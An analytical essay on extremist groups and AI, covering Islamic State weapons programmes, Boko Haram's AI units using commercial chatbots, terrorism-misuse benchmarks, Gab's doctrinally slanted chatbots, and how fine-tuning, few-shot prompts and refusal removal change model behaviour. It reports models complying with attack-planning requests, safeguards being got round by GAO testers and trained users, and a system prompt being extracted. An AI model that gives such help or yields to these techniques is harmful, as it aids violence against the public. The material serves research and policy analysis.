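Making weapons took a small share of the Islamic State's income. The committee in charge of developing and manufacturing them had a budget of just over $1 million a month, plus extra money for raw materials, according to UN News' *UN investigative team outlines findings around ISIL chemical weapons use*. Without the raw materials, that budget was about 1% of even the lowest estimate of the group's 2015 income.

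### Chemical weapons from a captured university

When the Islamic State took Mosul, it seized the university's laboratories, equipment and chemicals and made them the centre of a chemical weapons programme. This account comes from *ISIL (Da’esh) Chemical and Biological Weapons Program in Iraq*, a report by UNITAD, the United Nations team that investigated the group's crimes in Iraq. Payroll records show that more than 1,000 people worked in weapons production, hundreds of them on chemical weapons. The group advertised for scientists and drew some from the United States, France, Britain and Belgium.

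The programme developed at least eight toxic substances and tested some of them on prisoners. UNITAD says the programme turned two of the substances into usable weapons, though officials at an earlier UN briefing listed three. In March 2016 the group fired 42 projectiles at Taza Khurmatu, a Shia Turkmen town in northern Iraq, and at least 27 of them contained mustard gas. Two children died and thousands of people sought treatment. The investigators believe the group may have carried out at least 12 other chemical attacks in Iraq. *Islamic State Group Blamed for Chemical Attack in Syria* (Rozei, 2024) reports that inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found reasonable grounds to blame the group for a 2015 attack on the Syrian town of Marea.

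Paula Silfverstolpe, who led the UN inquiry, called the Islamic State's chemical weapons programme the most sophisticated that any non-state group had developed. That is fair for its organisation and its munitions, since no other non-state group had fitted a banned chemical agent to a projectile. Its chemistry was less ambitious than Aum's. The Islamic State made mustard gas, which armies used in the First World War, while Aum's chemists made nerve agents. Aum's two large sarin attacks also killed more people than the attack on Taza Khurmatu.

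Some of the staff were not believers. Suleiman al-Afari, an Iraqi government scientist, kept going to his office after the city fell, because government jobs were hard to get, and the new administrators eventually put him in charge of supplies for the chemical programme. *Rare interview with captured scientist raises alarm over Islamic State chemical weapons* (Field, 2019) retells his interview with The Washington Post, in which he said that the aim was mainly to frighten enemy troops and that the weapons were never of very dangerous quality. Afari was on death row in Iraqi Kurdistan and had reason to play down his work, but the low death toll at Taza Khurmatu fits his account.

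Iraqi courts have added little detail. A Baghdad court sentenced an engineer to death after he confessed to helping develop chemical weapons and missiles, according to Kurdistan 24's *Engineer in Iraq sentenced to death for helping IS create chemical weapons*. Iraqi News' *Iraq sentences Islamic State’s “chemical emir” to death* names a convicted developer, Zeyad Tarek, who may be the same man. Human rights activists say defendants in Iraq's Islamic State trials lack proper lawyers, so the confession is weak evidence.

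The Islamic State gained some of its scientists by capturing the city where they worked, whereas Aum had to convert its own. Capturing cities would not help a group much with AI, because few people can train frontier models and most of them live in places that no militia is likely to conquer.

### Consumer drones

The drone programme required less science and achieved more. Engineers modified cheap quadcopters, the small four-rotor drones that hobbyists fly, to drop grenades and other small bombs. At the programme's peak in spring 2017, the group carried out between 60 and more than 100 drone bombings a month, according to *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018). Military officials believe that these attacks killed more than a dozen people in all. The attacks injured many more, and one surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital received at least ten victims a day in February 2017.

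The American general commanding special operations called the drones the most daunting problem of 2016, because for a time his side had only small arms to use against them. By September 2017, as the group lost territory, reported drone sightings had fallen to seven a month.

The Islamic State bought its drones and parts from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two Bangladeshi brothers made some of the purchases through ordinary-looking technology firms in Britain and elsewhere. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at West Point, analysed papers from a drone facility near Mosul University, including checklists that pilots filled in before and after each flight. The group had copied the paperwork of a regular air force and used drones that others had invented.

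### The same income at today's AI prices

US prices have risen by about 40% since 2014, so the group's peak income would be worth between $2.7 billion and $4.1 billion today. The table compares this with the training costs given earlier and adds two groups that are still active. US officials said in 2024 that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, takes in over $100 million a year. In November 2025 they said that Iran had sent Hezbollah, the Lebanese Shia movement, more than $1 billion since January. This funding may well have fallen since then because of Iran's war with the United States and Israel.

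| Group and year | Income in today's money | Runs the size of Kimi K2.5 | Runs the size of GPT-5 | Days of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic State, 2014 | $2.7–4.1 billion | about 210–315 | 18–27 | 25–38 |
| Islamic State, 2016 | at most $1.2 billion | about 90 | 8 | 11 |
| Hezbollah, 2025 (from Iran only) | over $1 billion | about 77 | almost 7 | 9 |
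| al-Shabaab, 2024 | over $100 million | almost 8 | part of one | 1 |

The training-run columns again count only chip rental. Even so, a group that governs territory can have an income well above the price of a single large run. But none of these groups could match a leading AI company's spending for more than a few weeks.

### Why income is not free capital

An armed group that governs has already committed most of its income. If it stops paying its fighters, they may leave, and it would then lose the land that produces the money. According to WSVN, Peter Neumann, the director of ICSR, said the Islamic State's main sources of revenue depended on its continuing to capture territory. The weapons committee's budget may therefore be a better guide than total income to what such a group would spend on an uncertain technical project. That budget was about $17 million a year at today's prices,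 slightly more than the cost of renting the computing power for one training run the size of Kimi K2.5's.

Spending money abroad was also difficult. CNN (2015) reported that the United States and Iraq had cut about 90 captured bank branches off from the global financial system, which Szubin expected to hinder purchases of military and communications equipment. The group got round this partly with hawala, an informal network of money changers who settle debts among themselves without sending cash across borders. In 2014 one hawala office in western Iraq was handling about $500,000 a week. At that rate, a single office would need half a year to transfer enough money to rent computers for a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's, and almost six years for one the size of GPT-5's. The group could use many offices, but each large payment would increase the chance that somebody noticed.

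Building a data centre in its own territory would have been a worse option for the Islamic State. The chips for a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's would draw roughly four megawatts continuously, and the power supply and heavy cooling they need are visible from the air. From October 2015, American and allied aircraft bombed the group's oil wells, pumping stations and tankers, and by July 2016 US officials estimated that the strikes had halved its monthly oil revenue. The group could still produce some oil using makeshift refineries, but a wrecked cluster of advanced chips would have been almost impossible to replace.

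Air strikes weakened the chemical programme too. When Afari visited one production site in early 2016, he found badly trained and poorly equipped staff working in a car mechanic's shop. They could make a crude weapon, but nobody could train a large model with such staff and equipment. The group also lacked qualified people to run much of the industry it had captured, and it relied on the Syrian government's engineers to run gas plants in return for a share of the output.

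The obvious workaround would be to rent chips abroad through a front company, which is how the brothers bought drone parts. One phase of their purchases lasted from October 2014 to August 2015, longer than a 90-day training run. In December 2015 an American strike killed the younger brother in Syria, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several of his associates at about the same time. A front company might therefore survive long enough to finish one run, if the supplier didn't ask who the customer was.

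### Do terrorists invent?

The Islamic State's record fits the argument of *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, which Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian wrote for CSIS, a Washington think tank, in July 2026. They argue that terrorist groups are mostly conservative about technology because failure is so damaging. A new kind of bomb that doesn't explode wastes money and embarrasses the group, and testing it exposes members to surveillance. Guns and a few types of bomb work well enough, and they account for over 80% of attacks in the past decade. Terrorists are therefore "often capable adopters" of technology that companies and armies have already proved, and Byman and Subrahmanian expect them to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and open-source tools.

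Aum is the clearest exception, because it kept returning to exotic weapons through years of failure. Byman and Subrahmanian regard cults and nihilists as the greater danger in biological terrorism, because people who want the world to end have no supporters to protect and no political programme to damage. Their reasoning about the harm that failure does to a group therefore applies best to groups that want to survive, and an apocalyptic group may not want to. They also write that Aum achieved "limited weaponization", which is misleading in a passage about biological weapons, since only its chemical weapons worked.

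Byman and Subrahmanian explain the preference for proven tools partly by scarcity. But the Islamic State governed territory and had a billion dollars or more a year, factories and a university, and it still chose an old chemical weapon and consumer drones. It used its wealth to make weapons on a large scale. Investigators from Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, found a centrally controlled production system in Mosul, with common specifications and staff who inspected the finished weapons. Wealth evidently does not end the preference for proven tools, at least in a group that is fighting a war and needs to show results.

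Recent evidence also suggests that violent groups and individuals use tools made by others. *Tell me how to make a bomb* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism centre in The Hague, examines twelve violent plots in which people used AI chatbots. Because the study includes only plots that involved chatbots, it can't show how often terrorists use AI or whether some group is quietly building its own. DW reports that analysts believe al-Qaeda's affiliate in Mali has used AI to help modify its drones, though the evidence is indirect. This would be another case of adapting a tool that somebody else had made.

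The argument is less reassuring for open-weight models. Training a model from scratch requires invention on a scale that these groups have avoided, but fine-tuning a downloaded one is much closer to fitting a bomb to a shop-bought drone. Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke, writing for the Hudson Institute, likewise see only a moderate rise in the severity of the more likely threats, such as propaganda, but single out open-source models as a problem counter-terrorism agencies should not overlook.

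### How jihadist writers treat AI

Jihadist groups began advising their supporters on AI soon after chatbots became popular. In 2023 the Islamic State published a guide to using generative AI securely, and in February 2024 a media group associated with al-Qaeda announced an AI workshop, according to ADF Magazine. In *Making nightmares into reality*, Klepper (2025) describes militants who are experimenting with AI but aren't sure what to do with it.

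Sara Harmouch, a terrorism researcher at George Washington University, compared the two movements' writings in an article that Asia Times republished. She found that both use AI for similar purposes, including propaganda, recruitment and planning, but think about it differently. Writers linked to the Islamic State mostly treat AI as something to master now. In June 2025, the English-language magazine of its Afghan branch declared that learning about AI was an individual religious duty for every Muslim, a category jihadist ideologues often apply to defensive war. The publishers later withdrew the religious label, reportedly after other jihadists mocked it, but kept the practical advice on deepfakes and surveillance.

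Al-Qaeda's supporters also have practical guides, including one from 2024 on chatbots. Some ask whether AI changes the nature of war. In 2025 the Anaziat Foundation, a pro-al-Qaeda publisher, devoted six instalments of a series on the law of war to Arabic translations of Western writing about AI, cyberwar and strategy. The chosen texts repeatedly discuss will, endurance and human judgement, themes that suit a movement hoping to outlast better-armed enemies. Harmouch finds no conclusion against AI in the series, and one publisher's choice of translations is weak evidence of what al-Qaeda's leaders think.

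None of the texts she describes proposes that either movement build its own AI system. Some posts on al-Qaeda-linked channels even argued that relying on AI for religious research was a sign of ignorance. People who hold that view would have little use for a model trained to explain their doctrine, but their objection would not stop them from asking a chatbot about explosives. Indian investigators allege that a cell linked to al-Qaeda did this before a car bomb killed 11 people in Delhi in November 2025.

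## Boko Haram's use of commercial AI

The fullest evidence of how an armed extremist group uses AI from day to day comes from Boko Haram, a jihadist movement. The conflict around it has killed about 43,000 people and driven some 3.1 million from their homes, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's network, and a faction usually called JAS.

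In July 2026 Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published *God has helped us, and so will AI*, a report named after a former commander's remark. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, she held 57 face-to-face interviews in north-east Nigeria with 27 former members of the two factions. ADF Magazine reports that they included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who had last been involved in 2024. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. By then she had studied the movement for almost a decade, which helped her persuade people to talk.

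### Trainers, units and subscriptions

Both factions had outside help in learning to use AI. Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts, gave practical lessons and helped with problems afterwards. Former JAS members described similar training from different jihadist contacts. Juelich adds that other Islamic State affiliates have probably had the same lessons, because the organisation runs its provinces as one network. Her inference is reasonable, but her interviewees could speak only about Nigeria.

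Both factions then created specialist AI units of five to 20 people each. Leaders staffed them with trusted bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers, according to CounterVortex's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI*. The units questioned the models, turned the answers into advice for commanders and trained other users. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from contacts outside Nigeria. Interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

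Ordinary fighters generally could not use these tools. They passed questions up to a commander or a member of the unit, who consulted a model and sent the answer back down. This arrangement gave the leaders control over the tools and kept the factions from losing the skill when one knowledgeable member died or deserted.

### What the units used it for

Before an attack, the units used AI to identify captured military equipment, repair weapons and improve explosive devices. They also asked about logistics and how to keep their plans secret. Some questions were harmless on their own, such as how to jump trenches on motorcycles, which ISWAP members asked after trenches around army bases stopped their attacks. Juelich told AFP that safeguards should have stopped the requests about explosives, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Trained users sometimes got past those safeguards.

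Former members also described asking a model for tactical advice during operations and reviewing failures with it afterwards. One fighter recalled that his side had once sent 200 men into an attack and lost 60. He said they had learned from AI that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20.

Another former fighter explained the enthusiasm: "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy." A chatbot can supply some of the outside advice that Aum's biologists lacked, but the Nigerian units included people who already knew how to make bombs and could judge and test its answers. Their use of AI therefore does not show that a model can replace tacit knowledge in people who have none.

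### How much the AI added

Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the factions' fighting, and she does not claim that any of their attacks would have been impossible without it. In one passage she goes further, describing gains in areas such as recruitment, intelligence and the purchase of drone parts that together "enabled complex operations" such as coordinated drone attacks on several sites. Interviews alone cannot establish that the gains had this effect.

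The former members were recalling events from a year or more earlier, and people who have left an armed group may exaggerate what it could do or play down their own part. They may also have credited AI for changes that had other causes. Juelich thinks jihadist groups share knowledge of AI through the same channels they have long used to share weapons skills, drone techniques and battlefield tactics. A commander who learned to send smaller units could have got the idea from a chatbot, a foreign visitor or the experience of losing 60 men.

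Still, people from two rival factions, trained by different outsiders, gave broadly similar accounts, and it is hard to see why they would all have invented the units, the restricted access and the subscriptions. Those organisational details seem more reliable than any claim about bigger explosions. They are also notable because organisations usually get the most from AI by rearranging their work around it, as Hadley (2026) argues about the wider economy in *Guardrails Under Test*. He doubts that terrorist organisations are quicker at this than others, but Juelich's evidence suggests that Boko Haram's factions had begun reorganising in this way by 2024.

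### Newer models and their safeguards

The study mostly covers AI use in 2023 and 2024, and Juelich did not test whether the same tactics would work on the latest safeguards. According to ASIS, AI companies told The New York Times in July 2026 that their safety measures had improved significantly since the period studied. Two sets of tests from 2026, run by people not involved in Juelich's study, allow a partial check of this claim.

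Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, published a benchmark of 27 models on 1 July. The organisation's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) describes almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses of AI. Each prompt was a single question in English, and the testers did not follow up or retry after a refusal. They counted a response as "uplift" if it took the user further than ordinary web searches would have.

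The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15% they began with a refusal but then supplied the material anyway. Around a third of all responses, or about three-quarters of those that were not full refusals, gave an attacker usable help. The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives, but they complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about operational security and autonomous planning. Boko Haram's units had wanted help with secrecy and planning as well as with bombs. Compliance also ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the purpose the user gave, even when the technical content was unchanged.

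These averages are a poor guide to the services that Boko Haram used, because 23 of the 27 models were open-weight and four were closed. Third parties had stripped two of the open-weight models of their safeguards, and those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Without them, the share of helpful answers would probably still be above a quarter. The safest models were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so being open or closed did not determine a model's rank.

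Adam Hadley, who founded Tech Against Terrorism and directs the benchmark, treats every figure as a lower bound. That is fair in one respect, since a determined user would not stop at one question. But the pilot tested only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list, and models might do better or worse on the others, so it is less clear that the figures are lower bounds for the whole list.

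A larger run in October covered more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model failed if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100, so the failure rate does not mean that models answered three in five dangerous questions.

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all of which Juelich's interviewees had named. Its staff assigned each service at random to one of two scenarios, a bomb attack or an attack on the electrical grid, and ran each test once. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported on 18 November that all four services produced feasible plans in under 12 hours. Every time, safeguards reacted by refusing,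 removing information or suspending accounts, but the investigators got round them with common techniques.

GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including the commander of a city bomb squad. The services provided no new information, but GAO says they combined existing information into a plan within hours instead of weeks or months. GAO ran only one trial per service, so the test shows that such failures happen but not how often. GAO also did not disclose which service produced which plan, so readers cannot use the results to rank the companies.

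Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, told GAO that they continually test and update their systems and rely on several layers of security. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that all four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. They may well have, but the services may also have improved between 2024 and the spring of 2026, and GAO still succeeded with every one it tried. Safeguards that stop a casual user may not stop organised people with time to keep trying, such as GAO's investigators or Boko Haram's units.

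### Why rent and not build

According to these accounts, neither faction built or altered a model. Their members signed up for systems that companies had designed to be helpful and lawful, and used them to fight an insurgency. The cost was trivial. If all 20 members of a large unit subscribed to six services at $20 a month per service, a common price for a basic plan, the bill would be less than $30,000 a year. That is about 1/450 of the cost of renting chips for one training run the size of Kimi K2.5's.

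Access to commercial AI weakens the motive to fund a goal-divergent system. A faction that wants stronger bombs and fewer losses needs a model that is good at chemistry, machinery and tactics. It gains little if the model also reflects its creed. AI companies keep improving those skills for their customers, and the faction gets the benefit for the price of a subscription. Training its own model would take engineers and millions of dollars, and the result would probably be worse at the tasks the faction cares about.

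Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, though those deaths might have happened without AI. The pattern fits CSIS's view that terrorists adopt technology but seldom invent it.

The choice Boko Haram's factions made is weak evidence of what other groups would do. Nothing suggests that either faction had the engineers to train a large model, so their use of commercial AI doesn't show that they preferred it to building their own. Aum had more technical talent and often built equipment that it could have bought. Commercial AI is also a good substitute for a purpose-built tool, but a movement that wants a machine to preach its doctrine, or an agent to pursue its goal unsupervised, cannot get that just by opening an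 account.

The factions' leaders showed no sign of wanting an AI agent that acts independently. They did not let ordinary fighters ask a chatbot questions, so they seem unlikely to trust a system to choose its own steps. An apocalyptic leader might feel differently, especially one who believed the system was an instrument of prophecy.

Commercial services are also less suitable for the most destructive projects. Some former members told Juelich that they were open to mass-casualty weapons, although the factions' use of AI had remained conventional. Developing such weapons could require months of help on subjects that developers and governments watch especially closely. The developer could close a group's accounts halfway through and might report the group.

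### If the safeguards improve

Better safeguards would make commercial services less useful to these groups, and the obvious replacement is a downloaded model. Hadley accepts nearly all of the sceptics' argument that terrorists favour technology that is accessible, cheap, simple and easy to adapt. But he argues that an open-weight model without safeguards meets all of those conditions, and no company can monitor or withdraw it. Some extremists may already be switching to such models. In April 2026 researchers at a counter-terrorism centre of the US Department of Homeland Security told lawmakers that extremists were increasingly turning to "uncensored" models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026).

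Such a move would require substantial hardware. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Hadley accepts that a private individual could not run it at home. He regards this as a logistical problem, since someone with enough hardware could host a stripped version in a permissive country and let others open accounts. ISWAP already relies on contacts abroad for laptops and subscriptions, and those contacts could perhaps provide such a service too.

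A faction running a model on its own laptops would have to use a much smaller one, and removing safeguards cannot add knowledge that a model lacks. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports tests of Apertus, a Swiss open model, on military knowledge that might help insurgents. Neither the normal versions nor those with their safeguards removed gave any useful information in the cases analysed. This is one model, tested by its own developers, and stronger open models might well give insurgents more help. But a faction that replaced a capable commercial service with an unrestricted model could find the new model of little use.

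If a group moved to a model running on its own machines, developers and the police would also lose warnings. GAO's prompts triggered safeguards in every test, and some led to account suspensions. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model, ABC News reports. Still, losing these warnings is a poor reason to keep commercial safeguards weak, because finding, hosting and maintaining a model takes far more work than paying for a subscription, and many groups would do it badly.

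A model without safeguards would still not be goal-divergent. But a faction that switched to one would have to learn to run, and perhaps alter, its own model, and those are most of the skills it would need to train the model in its doctrine.

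## Gab AI and other chatbots made by extremists

Unlike Boko Haram's factions, the social network Gab wants chatbots that promote its ideology. It has openly built far-right doctrine into them since 2024, and its founder, Andrew Torba, has explained why.

Torba started Gab in 2016. It briefly went offline in 2018, after the man who attacked the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh turned out to have posted threats on the site. The network is small, with an estimated 100,000 active users in 2022 out of five million accounts, according to Surf Wiki's *Gab (social network)*.

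### A plan to train on Gab's own posts

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, Torba called on fellow Christians to enter the "AI arms race". He complained that every system Gab had tried had a "liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview", as Thalen reports in *‘Based AI’*. He said that if Christians did not build their own AI, their enemies would control the distribution of information and suppress the truth of God's word.

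Torba said he would train the system on 744 million Gab posts, probably along with the Bible and messages from /pol/, a 4chan board notorious for racism, according to VICE's *White Supremacist Networks Gab and 8Kun Are Training Their Own AI Now*. At 40 tokens a post (a token is a word or part of one), the Gab posts come to about 30 billion tokens, or 1% of Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models. They could give a model its tone and opinions, but not most of the knowledge a useful assistant needs.

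Gab released its first product, an image generator called Gabby, in February 2023. VICE found that Gabby would not produce pictures of naked people, so Gab had filters from the start.

Jim Watkins owns 8kun, the message board where the QAnon conspiracy theory flourished, and was meanwhile training an AI system on the site's content. A year later, its published answers were close to incoherent, Gilbert reported in *Gab’s Racist AI Chatbots Have Been Instructed to Deny the Holocaust* (WIRED, February 2024). Watkins revealed little about his method, so the cause could have been the data, the engineering or both.

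### Arya and ninety others

Gab launched its chatbots in January 2024 and within weeks offered 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler, Donald Trump and Ted Kaczynski, who killed three people with letter bombs. The Hitler character's answers denied the Holocaust, as did those of some characters not based on historical figures.

The default character was Arya. When given prompts designed to expose its instructions, it produced a list of beliefs, including that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated, that climate change is a scam and that the 2020 US election was rigged. The list also included opposing vaccines, treating the "great replacement" (a conspiracy theory about the deliberate displacement of white populations) as a valid idea, and always writing "illegal aliens" instead of "undocumented immigrants".

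Chatbots sometimes invent instructions when users ask to see theirs, so the list alone would be weak evidence. But Arya's answers about the election and the climate matched the list. Torba also did not deny that Gab had slanted its chatbots, and he treated the slant as a selling point.

It is still unclear which model Gab AI runs on. WIRED could not find out in 2024, and on the Parallel Polis Podcast Torba has said only that Gab has "our own model that is uncensored". He could mean a model that Gab trained from scratch or a downloaded one that it modified. Modifying a downloaded model would be far cheaper. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI* says that Gab trained the model on posts from its own site, but also says that no details of the training are public.

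By mid-2026 Gab was mostly advertising other companies' models. The App Store description of Gab AI lists GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and DeepSeek in a single app, with software that picks a model for each request. Several of these models come from the companies whose worldview Torba had called satanic. The description doesn't mention Arya or any doctrine, though customer reviews still praise Arya, one of them for its "moral Christian base".

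### Users and money

Torba told WIRED in 2024 that the AI service was gaining 100,000 users a week without any marketing. When asked for evidence, he replied that he was the chief executive and had told them the number. At that rate, the service would have gained as many users each week as Gab's estimated active membership in 2022.

From 12 July 2025, users of X, formerly Twitter, could tag Gab's account in a post and get a reply from its chatbot, Arya. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate, a campaign group, counted more than 92,000 posts that tagged the account in the first few weeks and over 56,000 replies, which together drew about nine million views. Roughly a quarter of the account's posts concerned Jews, antisemitism or Israel. The timing helped Gab, because Grok, the chatbot built into X, had called itself "MechaHitler" four days earlier. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *MechaHitler and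 the New Age of Digital Antisemitism* describes how Torba praised Grok's outburst and used it to promote his own product.

Some of Gab's money comes from subscriptions. Gab AI is listed on the Canadian App Store at $9.99 a week, with packs of extra credits for up to $69.99. If one in a hundred of Gab's 100,000 active users subscribed at that price, Gab would take in about 520,000 Canadian dollars a year before Apple's commission. That is around 3% of the cost of renting the chips for a training run the size of Kimi K2.5's. A business like this can pay to use and alter models, but it would struggle to train a good one, even with several times as many subscribers.

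### Torba's defence, and "Tay's Law"

Torba argues that every chatbot carries the bias of its creators, and that most of those creators are on the left. Some evidence supports this. WIRED cites research from August 2023 that found a liberal lean in ChatGPT, and Thalen describes ChatGPT refusing to write a positive poem about Trump and then writing one about Joe Biden. AI companies decide which views their models will express, and they are not always even-handed.

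He also told WIRED that Gab's platform is "unbiased and uncensored in that it allows various views". The other characters partly support this claim. They included Biden, Mother Teresa, a trans activist called Dakota and a character named Far-Left Helen, and both Dakota and Helen fiercely denounced Gab and Torba. The claim fits Arya much less well. In July 2025 Torba was advertising Arya as the only model that consistently lands in the right-wing part of a political test. An instruction to believe that the Holocaust is exaggerated also puts a falsehood into the answers rather than lifting a restriction.

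When the World Jewish Congress reported that Gab had trained a Hitler chatbot to spread Holocaust denial, Torba called the report bogus, according to the Daily Dot. Gab may not have trained the chatbot in the technical sense, since a few lines of instructions would have had the same effect.

Torba's complaint reflects a belief that any sufficiently advanced AI becomes a white supremacist unless its makers hold it back. *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Koblentz-Stenzler, 2024) found this belief across Gab, 4chan and 8chan in 2023. Users there call it Tay's Law, after a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and withdrew within 16 hours because it was posting Nazi slogans. Some people object to the orthogonality thesis on the grounds that a clever enough mind will find the moral truth and follow it, and Tay's Law is a far-right version of that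 objection.

The evidence suggests that chatbots do not become extremist on their own. Microsoft's Tay posted slogans because 4chan users had organised to feed it offensive material. If chatbots did become extremist on their own, Gab would not have needed to give Arya a list of views to express.

### How a doctrine gets into a model

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its developer trains it by lowering a quantity called the loss:

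L(w) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; w)

Here xₜ is the token at position t in a training text, the tokens before the semicolon are the ones that precede it, and w is the model's weights. The loss is large when the model gives low probability to the actual next token. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each reducing the loss a little.

Fine-tuning continues this process on a new, much smaller collection of text, starting from the weights that the original developer has already paid for. If the collection consists of racist forum posts, racist continuations become more probable, whatever the user types. A system prompt adds a passage about what Arya believes to the beginning of the text from which the model calculates its probabilities, and leaves the weights unchanged.

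A system prompt changes a model's behavior only while it is in use. Even then, the model keeps any tendency to refuse that its developer trained into the weights, which may conflict with the prompt. Users can also sometimes extract the prompt, as happened with Arya. Fine-tuning lasts, and it can weaken refusals as well as change the opinions a model expresses, but it requires access to the weights or a developer willing to fine-tune the model for the customer.

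Neither method adds much ability. A few thousand examples can change which answers a model tends to give, but nearly all its ability in code, chemistry or grammar still comes from the initial, expensive training. Hadley similarly argues in *Guardrails Under Test* that capability sets the upper limit of a threat, and that a model's disposition determines what it will do within that limit.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, tested two families of open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, on dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking. It compared versions with and without safeguards, in sizes from half a billion to 405 billion parameters. The larger the model, the more dangerous capability it showed once the safeguards were removed. Anyone who removes the safeguards from a large model therefore gains access to dangerous abilities that its developer built.

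### From ten hours of training to three examples

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism, in California, first tried the slower method, fine-tuning, on GPT-2, which was OpenAI's best model at the time. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) summarise the work in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The Middlebury team assembled four sets of extremist writing, one each for white supremacy, Islamism, anarchism and Marxism-Leninism, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. The team then examined the most distinctive words in each copy's output and tested whether software could sort the output by ideology. They concluded that the copies picked up their ideologies fairly quickly and stayed consistent. These measures are rough, because a text can use an ideology's vocabulary without making an argument.

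A year later, two of the same researchers, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), reported in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* that fine-tuning GPT-2 on the manifestos of white supremacist killers took 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented machine. At a few dollars an hour, that would have cost tens of dollars. But everything the fine-tuned model wrote sounded like a manifesto, and a white supremacist version was hard to convert into an Islamist one.

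The researchers did not have to train GPT-3, OpenAI's next model. They first asked it plain questions about QAnon, and its answers were neutral and mostly accurate. In one, it stated that there was no evidence that "Q", the movement's anonymous prophet, worked in military intelligence. They then asked the same questions after giving the model three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's point of view. This time it answered that Q was a high-level government insider exposing the "Deep State", and it added details of the theory that were not in the three examples.

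McGuffie and Newhouse took their samples from the first or second attempt to avoid picking only the best, but they show only a handful of outputs and give no overall success rate. They also did not test whether the text persuaded anybody, so their warning about large-scale radicalisation goes beyond their evidence. They did show that the same weights produced both the neutral and the conspiratorial answers, and that a short piece of text could switch between them. Gab's 91 characters seem to use the same technique. Writing 91 prompts is much less work than training 91 models, and a single model heavily fine-tuned on Gab's doctrine would probably have played Far-Left Helen badly, just as Middlebury's white supremacist model was poor at writing as an Islamist.

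Three examples were enough because GPT-3 had already learned about QAnon from the internet. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) estimate that Dolma contains hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist or hateful content. They had models classify a random sample of 200,000 documents, and Mattheis, a specialist in extremist speech, then read 30 that the models had flagged. She judged ten to be extremist and six more to be hate speech. The other 14 were something else, such as news reports, but the models must also have missed some real cases. None of the 30 contained jihadist propaganda. If developers filtered out extremist material, a doctrine would be harder to elicit with a prompt, but a group with its own archive could still teach the model that doctrine by fine-tuning.

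### Open weights and amateurs

For extremists, GPT-3's great disadvantage was that it ran on OpenAI's computers. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, avoided that problem by fine-tuning an open model, GPT-J, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's /pol/ board. He named it GPT-4chan and let it post on the board through automated accounts. Kilcher was a provocateur rather than an extremist, but Koblentz-Stenzler found that far-right users were sharing his model in 2023.

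In February 2023 Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on 4chan. Siegel (2023), in *‘RedPilled AI’*, found users there exchanging guides to altering the model and, within two weeks of the leak, showing off versions that produced antisemitic conspiracy theories. Siegel worked from screenshots and could not tell how the users had changed the model. In some cases they may only have prompted it to produce the output, without altering the model itself.

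Removing a model's refusals has since become very easy. One technique finds and cancels the part of the weights responsible for refusing, which can take a few minutes on a cheap laptop. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, listed over 6,000 models altered in this way by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The people who download them include security researchers and makers of pornography. The alteration removes the main obstacle to a prompt that tells a model to follow a doctrine, though it does not add any doctrine itself.

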